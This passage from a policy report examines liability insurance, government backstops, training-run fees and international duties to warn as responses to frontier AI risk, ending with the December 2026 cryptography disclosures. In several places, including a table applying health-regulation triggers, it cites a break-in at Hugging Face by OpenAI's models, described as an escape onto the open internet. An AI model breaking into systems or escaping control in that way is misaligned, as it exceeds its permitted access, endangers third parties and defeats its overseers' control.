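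Leung and colleagues also see the lack of a suitable measure as the main obstacle, because a badly chosen trigger can leave a real loss unpaid. This happened with the pandemic bonds the World Bank sold in 2017. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. They paid nearly $200 million for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

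Reti and Weil would reward safety by tying each developer's interest rate to an independent index of its safety practices, which would draw on the methods of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. They think this would make even extinction less likely, but the sums are too small for that. Halving a $10 million annual payment would save a developer $5 million a year, which is unlikely to change the plans of a company that can afford a $1.5 billion settlement.

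The bonds are also less attractive to investors than hurricane bonds, because an AI disaster would probably lower AI companies' share prices too. Investors could offset this by betting against technology stocks. Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't trust the trigger.

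### A government backstop

A government can borrow far more than any insurer. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for large, correlated AI losses, with private layers below it as in the Price-Anderson Act, and introduce it in stages. CSIS recommends starting with a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation, because pricing the risk requires data. The database would help most in pricing the lower layers, since it will contain few or no catastrophes.

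*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the rest. In the nuclear scheme, the reactor owners' pool pays for the largest accidents, so taxpayers would probably have to pay sooner under Stetler's plan.

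A government backstop affects developers' incentives to reduce risk. Suppose again that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and that a $20 million safeguard would halve the risk. Private layers would pay the first $15 billion of the loss, and the government would pay the other $85 billion.

| Who benefits from the safeguard | Expected saving per year |
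|---|---|
| Private layers | $7.5 million |
| Taxpayers | $42.5 million |

The safeguard is worth buying for society as a whole, but the industry would lose $12.5 million a year on it. If the government charged a fixed fee of $85 million a year, taxpayers would break even on average, but the industry would still lose money on the safeguard. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the fee fell when the risk did.

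Existing government programmes have mostly not charged according to risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that the fee for the government's nuclear indemnity was a fixed multiple of a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely. The American terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, although the government can recover some of its money later through a surcharge on policies. The National Flood Insurance Program charged many homeowners less than their risk warranted, and it built up so much debt that Congress cancelled $16 billion of it in 2017.

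Trout and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest profit. But no accident has been large enough to require the government's share of the money, so the profit doesn't show that the fees were high enough.

Trout argues that taxpayers already provide a backstop in practice, even without a law requiring it, because no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse. If Congress openly committed to a backstop in advance, it could demand something in return, such as better security, more transparency or payments from developers. After a disaster, it would be too late to bargain. But Leung and colleagues observe that a backstop has little political support now because no AI disaster has forced governments and insurers to create one. Congress also tends to make such deals when an industry needs them, and frontier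 developers are already operating without one.

### Damages for near misses

Some losses would be too large even for a government to compensate. Weil has proposed using ordinary lawsuits to make companies take these losses into account. If a company caused a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe. The company would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe could put it out of business.

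Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of $10 trillion that nobody could compensate. The expected loss is

1/10,000 × $10 trillion = $1 billion

Suppose also that there is a 1 in 100 chance of a related accident that the company could pay for. The court can charge for the larger risk only if that accident happens, so it must multiply the $1 billion by 100.

$1 billion ÷ 1/100 = $100 billion

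That may itself be more than the company has. The last column of the next table shows how much a company worth $50 billion would pay on average for the extra damages, ignoring the accident's other costs.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Extra damages needed | Expected payment by a $50 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $500 million |
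| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $50 million |

The method works in the first row because the company can pay in full. In the last row, the company faces only a twentieth of the cost it should. Weil's proposal therefore suits catastrophes that would come after common, moderate accidents, but does little about one that would probably come without warning.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, a punitive award of nine times that would be $900 million, less than 1% of the $100 billion.

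Trout, arguing for a rival plan, adds that it may be hard to find accidents that are related to the catastrophe in the right way, and that courts' estimates would vary widely. In a case over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a jury would have to estimate how likely a similar escape was to end in catastrophe, with no past example to go on, and two juries could easily differ by a factor of 100. Trout also thinks companies might get more for their money from good lawyers than from safety.

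Large damages would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses. The aviation database that CSIS wants to copy depends on giving pilots who report their own honest mistakes confidentiality and some protection from penalties. A government that wanted both large damages and open reporting would have to keep such reports out of court, and victims' lawyers would then lose some of their best evidence.

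### A fee on each training run

Trout instead proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used and adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a regular survey would estimate how likely they were. The respondents would include the developers, who know their models best but would also gain the most from understating the risk.

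Trout would deal with this using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The question might be whether a model of a given size has more than a 1% chance of causing a particular disaster within ten years. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of experts will say yes, but 30% do. "Yes" is then surprisingly common, and each answer earns the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

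Score for "yes" = ln(30% ÷ 20%) ≈ 0.41

Score for "no" = ln(70% ÷ 80%) ≈ −0.13

The full method also rewards accurate predictions. It encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes will expect more people to say yes than the other experts predict, and so expects to score better by answering yes. This works only if most of the others are also honest.

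A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from a good score. Trout suggests either making the rewards for scoring well much larger or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers would affect only its rivals' fees, so it might exaggerate the danger. Trout would make independent experts the large majority of respondents, fine anyone who colluded and reward whistleblowers. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

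Even if the survey works perfectly, it measures only what experts sincerely believe, and they may be wrong. The fee is also extremely sensitive to their answers because the potential loss is so large. At $10 million per death, the death of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations.

| Chance that a training run leads to extinction | Fee |
|---|---|
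| 1 in a billion | $80 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in a million | $80 billion |

A large developer could easily pay the first fee, but the last would stop almost any developer. No evidence can distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in a million, and many experts' estimates are far higher than either. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless was 5%. A fee based on a probability close to 5% would amount to a ban, however the government divided it between training runs.

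The US government could in principle borrow enough to pay many of the victims of a $10 trillion disaster, a sum equal to roughly two years of federal revenue. After extinction, no one would be left to compensate, and Trout acknowledges that governments are also judgment-proof against this risk, meaning they could not pay the damages. For extinction risk, the fee is therefore a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm or risk they impose on others. It can help only by persuading developers to take less risk or by funding research that reduces it.

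Trout would spend the money on safety research through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. The total for each project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one company gives $4 million, the project gets just that. If four companies give $1 million each, it gets

(√1 + √1 + √1 + √1)² = $16 million

The government adds the other $12 million. The scheme favours research that several developers find useful, but it also gives one company a reason to pose as four. It could also underfund research that no developer wants, such as a study showing that a profitable kind of model can't be made safe.

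### Victims in other countries

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and an American fee or backstop might not pay them anything. Tran lists what an international compensation system might need, including strict liability, a single responsible party and a shared fund, but does not design one because she thinks governments are unlikely to agree.

Her examples show why foreign victims may go uncompensated. A company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American developer's freely available model. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice, patients could probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the developer would owe them anything. Courts would also have to decide which country's law applied, and some countries have weak courts and hardly any liability insurance. Even victims with a clear case can be turned away by courts in the developer's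 home country, as the Bhopal victims were when the American judge sent their lawsuits to India.

Tran also discusses compensation for vaccine injuries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the vaccine-sharing programme COVAX set up a fund for people in 92 poorer countries, paid for by a levy of 10 cents a dose. Claimants did not have to prove that anyone had been careless, but they gave up the right to sue if they accepted payment. The fund based its payments partly on average income in the claimant's country, so it paid less for a death in a very poor country than for the same death in a richer one. The designers of an AI fund would have to decide whether to link payments to income in this way.

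It would also be hard to raise enough money through a levy. If frontier developers sold $100 billion of services a year and paid 1% of that into a fund, the fund would take a century to collect $100 billion, ignoring interest. It could pay for moderate accidents, or promise to collect more after a large one, as the oil funds do. Victims would also find it harder to show which product was involved than COVAX claimants did, since medical records usually show who received a vaccine, while many victims of a cyberattack would never learn which model the attackers had used.

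A country with frontier AI developers could let foreign victims sue in its courts on the same terms as its own citizens, without waiting for a treaty. In the United States, this would mean asking Congress to expose American companies to claims from people who can't vote in US elections.

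## Duties to warn and consult other countries

A timely warning from a government can sometimes help people abroad more than a court can afterwards. International law requires such warnings for some industrial hazards, but governments have often given them late. The rules work best when officials can tell which country is in danger, usually because it is downwind, downstream or just across a border.

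### From Trail Smelter to Pulp Mills

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Lawyers call this transboundary harm, meaning damage in one country from an activity in another. Canada and the United States took the dispute to a tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. A private company owned the smelter, but the tribunal held Canada responsible for it and ordered limits on the smelter's emissions.

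The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, recognised a duty to warn in 1949. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty of prevention in 19 articles. They apply to lawful activities whose physical consequences could do significant harm in another state, even if the probability of a disaster is low and the two states don't share a border. The state where the activity takes place, called the state of origin, must assess the risk before approving the activity. If the assessment finds a risk of significant harm, the state of origin must notify the states likely to be harmed and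 wait up to six months for their replies. It must then consult them if they ask. If they can't agree, the state of origin may go ahead, but it has to take the other states' interests into account.

This is a duty to take care, so an accident doesn't by itself prove that a state broke it. The articles are not a treaty, although the Court has treated some of the same duties as binding on all states.

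In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over mills on a river they share. In 2010 it held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, but it left the contents of the assessment to each state. It also found that Uruguay had authorised two mills without first informing the commission that manages the river for both countries. The Court found that Argentina had not proved that the one mill in operation was polluting the river unlawfully. The only remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had failed in its duty to inform, and the mill stayed open.

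### The 2025 climate opinion

Each of these disputes had one state of origin and one affected state. In July 2025 the Court gave its opinion on climate change, where every country is both. The judges found unanimously that the duty to prevent significant harm covers greenhouse gas emissions. Other countries' emissions don't excuse a state's own, and a state can break the duty by failing to regulate private companies. But a state seeking compensation would need to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its own loss.

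The opinion isn't binding and concerns the environment, but it removes one possible objection to applying the duty to AI, which is that the duty doesn't cover harms with many sources and worldwide victims at all. However, the Court could rely on decades of scientific assessments that governments had approved line by line, and nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophes.

The Commission's requirement of physical consequences is another difficulty. A pathogen designed with a model's help would meet it, and so might a cyberattack that shut down hospital equipment. Widespread AI-assisted fraud probably would not, even if it cost more.

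### Consultation before a project begins

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, has 45 parties, nearly all of them European. A country that plans a refinery, nuclear power station or other project listed in the treaty must notify any country where the project is likely to do significant harm, no later than it tells its own public. If the notified country decides to take part, its residents get the same opportunity to comment as residents of the country planning the project. The governments then discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. The country planning the project must take due account of the comments and discussions and send the notified country its final decision with reasons, but the notified country can't veto the project.

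A country that thinks it should have received a notification can ask for one. If the two governments disagree about the likely harm, it can take the dispute to a commission of scientific experts. Romania did this in 2004 over a canal that Ukraine was digging through the Danube delta. In 2006 the experts unanimously found that the canal was likely to do significant harm in Romania, but Ukraine had already opened part of it.

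The UN Economic Commission for Europe also runs the 1992 Industrial Accidents Convention, which covers chemical sites. Authorities identify these sites by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, as under Seveso, and by location. They include sites within 15 kilometres of a border if an accident could cause a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud. For spills into water, they include sites anywhere in the area that drains into a shared river or lake. They tell the neighbouring country about each site, and the two governments have to make their emergency plans compatible and keep contact points that can pass on a warning at any hour.

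### Hinkley Point C

In March 2013 the British government approved Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant on the Somerset coast about 250 kilometres from Ireland, without notifying other countries under the Espoo Convention. It had concluded that the plant was not likely to affect them significantly, because an accident bad enough to do so was extremely improbable. An Irish conservation body, An Taisce, challenged the approval in the English courts and lost in 2014.

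The committee that oversees compliance with the Convention disagreed. After complaints from a German member of parliament and an Irish environmental group, it found in 2016 that Britain should have notified the countries a severe accident might affect, because nobody could rule out significant harm to them. Justice Spina reasoned similarly in the Boston laboratory case, where he also set aside how unlikely a release was.

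In 2017 the Convention's officials asked Britain to consider suspending work until other countries had said whether they wanted to take part, but construction continued. The finding still had some effect on later projects, since Britain notified other European countries about its next nuclear plant, Sizewell C.

Belarus did worse when it built a nuclear plant at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. In 2019 the Convention's members found that Belarus had not properly justified its choice of site to Lithuania, and the plant began producing electricity the following year. The Convention can embarrass a government and give foreign residents information, but it has never had the power to stop a reactor.

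### Warnings after an accident

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and staff first suspected a leak of their own. Soviet officials initially told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. Moscow announced it on television that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. (Foreign victims' lack of compensation was a separate failure.)

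When the Sandoz fire polluted the Rhine in November 1986, governments downstream complained that the formal alarm came long after the pollution had begun. Waterworks there needed to know when to close their intakes. The Rhine countries later improved their chain of warning centres and developed a computer model that predicts when a spill will reach each point on the river.

Governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of Chernobyl. If radioactive material from an accident may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety, the state of origin must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then details such as the weather and the likely cause. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although the five main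 nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily.

The country where an accident happens decides for itself whether the accident has reached the threshold for warning others. In April 2011 TEPCO released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water from Fukushima into the sea, and South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it. Japan denied breaking any obligation. In the autumn of 2017, detectors across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium-106. French and German experts traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia might have had no duty to report the release even if it had admitted it.

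The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, have a more precise trigger. Health officials must assess an urgent event within 48 hours by asking four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a country must report even a single case. The WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries and ask the government concerned to respond within 24 hours.

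That power mattered at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the website of the city's health commission. It asked China for information on 1 January and received a late reply on 3 January. South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021. Within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa, which gave other governments a reason to delay reporting future outbreaks. The regulations tell countries not to restrict travel more than necessary, but they contain no penalties for excessive restrictions or late reporting.

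### Applying the steps to a frontier model

An AI model can have several states of origin, whereas a reactor has only one. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model in Singapore and publishes the weights, and a criminal in Brazil uses it to attack a hospital in Kenya. China could have regulated the developer, Singapore could have regulated the data centre, and Brazil could have policed the criminal. For a decision to release a model, the best candidate for state of origin is the state with legal authority over the developer, because it can stop the release. After an attack, the best candidate may be the state where the attacker is, if that is known.

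An AI harm could affect any country, so geography would not help the state of origin decide which countries to warn. Nuclear and health officials report once to an international body, which informs other countries. This works better than having the state of origin try to contact all 192 other members of the United Nations, but no such body exists for AI. If the danger came from one piece of software, the countries that used it most would need the warning first.

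The questions in the health regulations offer a workable model for deciding when to send a warning. The next table applies them to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

| Question | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Doubtful, since the known damage was limited |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes |
| Significant risk of spreading to other countries? | Yes, because the models were active on the open internet |
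| Significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably not |

The answer to two of the questions is yes, so the American government would have had to notify other countries within 24 hours of its assessment, long before anyone could measure the damage. Early notice would still depend on OpenAI telling the government promptly, and OpenAI may not have realised at once what its models had done. Governments could also make some events always notifiable, as a single case of smallpox is. The theft of a frontier model's weights would suit this rule, because other countries can't see it happen.

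A duty to notify other countries before a model is released needs a different trigger. A common threshold, such as the model's success at attacking a standard test network, would be better than the danger levels in developers' safety frameworks. Each company sets its own levels and could avoid notification by setting them high.

Consultation without a veto could still be useful. The American government already gets access to some models up to 30 days before release. It could use part of that time to send other governments a summary of the risk assessment, invite objections and answer them in writing. Those governments might ask for a week's delay, or for early access to the model so that their own experts could use it to look for flaws in hospital and power-grid software. The Commission's six-month period would be too long for most models but reasonable for a change in the safety standards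 that all models must meet.

A government would need some reason to agree to warn and consult other countries about its AI developers. Most members of the Espoo Convention have neighbours' projects to worry about as well as their own, so they benefit from a mutual duty. Few countries have a frontier AI developer, so most could not offer the same in return. But the United States and China are exposed to each other's models, so each would have a reason to warn and consult the other in return for the same.

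### What binds governments in late 2026

The duty to prevent transboundary harm binds every state in principle, but no court has applied it to an AI model. The United States signed the Espoo and Industrial Accidents Conventions but ratified neither, and China has joined neither. The conventions' lists of hazardous activities do not include AI in any case.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that appear in research or in private companies. The treaty sets no deadline for reporting an accident, and it exempts activities that protect national security. The United States signed it in 2024, but signing without ratifying doesn't commit a country to these duties.

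The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This applies to an American developer if its model is on the EU market, but nobody then has to warn countries outside the EU, such as Kenya. The Act allows EU officials to share confidential information with regulators in those countries if they have a confidentiality agreement, but doesn't require them to.

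Government AI institutes have worked together since November 2024 in a network of ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. They have tested models together and compared their methods. Members have no duty to report an accident, and China doesn't belong to the network. The UN has a scientific panel that writes assessments of AI and an annual dialogue where governments discuss them. Neither has the power to demand information from a developer.

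The UN's cybersecurity measures come closer to what an AI warning system would need. In 2015 UN members endorsed a set of voluntary norms, one of which asks them to encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities and to share information about remedies. Since 2024 the UN has also kept a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a serious cyber incident. Governments could already use the directory to warn each other about a dangerous AI model, but they are not required to.

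Tran suggests that a sudden AI emergency might create a brief opportunity for cooperation, because countries could see that acting alone would not be enough. She also notes that security interests give governments strong reasons to act alone. Both pressures were visible in the first week of December 2026.

### The cryptography discoveries

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they were always there and engineers can't simply patch them. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that should also withstand quantum computers.

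The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not say whether they had told any other government. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

The public first heard about the discoveries on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices issued a joint statement. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, which protects the American government's most sensitive systems and also spies on foreign communications, separately urged operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice that night.

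The public warnings did not tell foreign officials which cryptographic methods were weak. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA told operators to remove several widely used methods but did not say that anyone had broken them. The NSA also suggested that a larger version of RSA, a method that protects much of the internet, might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes parts of both warnings. A foreign ministry that read both would not have known whether to trust the larger version of RSA for another year.

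Britain knew more about the discovery than most countries did. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The prime minister's office also endorsed the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

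The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), the NCSC also advised organisations that cryptography was developing faster than they were used to. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. AI companies are obvious targets for foreign spies and can change their software quickly, so the gap doesn't prove that Britain's deadline is too late. But an outsider can't tell how much of the gap is due to what the companies know.

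Germany's cybersecurity agency issued its own call for stronger encryption on 3 December, according to Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026). Other European officials had to reassure the public without reliable information, according to a Politico report summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, told Politico he expected Europeans to get the most important information late. European governments had been in a similar position in the spring, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software.

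By the end of the week, American officials and the two companies were coordinating their statements to calm people down. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets. According to Constantin's *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (2026), Axios then reported on 6 December that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption if they had more computing power. If that is right, the danger depends partly on who else has enough computing power, which other governments would badly want to know.

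### Secrecy and the claims of other countries

Naming a weak algorithm tells attackers where to look, and the risk of a leak grows with every government told. If each government independently had a 1% chance of leaking the secret, telling five would create about a 5% chance of a leak, and telling all 193 UN members would raise it to 86%. Some governments would also use the information themselves. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and described it as a matter for national security. If so, the main potential attackers are governments, which would also receive any official warning.

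The remedy is also already public. A country can move to post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with the older methods, so every government could act on the NSA's announcement.

It did not tell them where to start. Suppose a health ministry runs 1,000 computer systems, of which 200 use the weak method, and can upgrade 200 a year. If it knows which method is weak, it can fix all 200 in a year. If it has to upgrade in random order, it will fix only about 40 in the first year and need five years to be sure of fixing them all. The delay matters because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Knowing the method would help much less if nearly every system used it, as is often the case with RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

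Other countries also have reason to distrust the NSA, which could use the weaknesses against them while they wait for details. It previously kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could use it for spying, and it told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to about 150 countries, disrupting a third of the hospital trusts in England. Many victims had not installed the fix, so an earlier warning would not have saved them all, but it would have given them more time.

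American officials have made the same complaint as the Europeans. In 2017 researchers told Intel about serious flaws, later called Spectre and Meltdown, in the processors of most of the world's computers. Before the news broke in January 2018, Intel told some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government. Members of Congress were angry that companies close to a rival government might have learned of the flaws before their own government did.

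Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the secrecy also keeps independent experts from speaking. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have promised not to reveal them and could lose access to further information if they did. NIST, the American agency responsible for civilian standards, named no algorithms in its only statement that week. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the danger is as limited as officials say.

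Anthropic had handled a different discovery more openly. It showed a theoretical attack on some of the newer, lattice-based methods to a panel of outside cryptographers and to the US government, then published it on 30 November, so that anyone abroad could read the mathematics. Within two days the NCSC told British organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026). Warnings should work this way, but this case was easier because the attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has yet built.

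The duty of prevention is hard to apply to the secret discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI did not create the weaknesses, so the United States is not the state of origin in the way that the Soviet Union was at Chernobyl. Its position is more like that of Albania, which knew about mines that someone else may have laid, although those mines were in Albania's own waters and these weaknesses exist in every country. The United States would be the state of origin if someone stole one of the unreleased models and used it to attack other countries, so its duty of care applies more clearly to guarding the models than to sharing the mathematics.

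The Commission's articles suggest a compromise: a state may withhold information vital to its national security, as long as it cooperates in good faith and provides as much as it can. The United States could tell other governments confidentially which methods and key sizes to replace first, and by when, without explaining the attack. Britain's briefing shows that a private channel can work with a close intelligence partner. This would be harder with a government that the NSA spies on, and harder still with China, whose AI laboratories might find the same weaknesses on their own.

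The NSA currently decides who receives which information. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge whether European networks are safe. If the Espoo Convention covered such risks, their governments could at least ask for a notification and take a refusal to independent experts.
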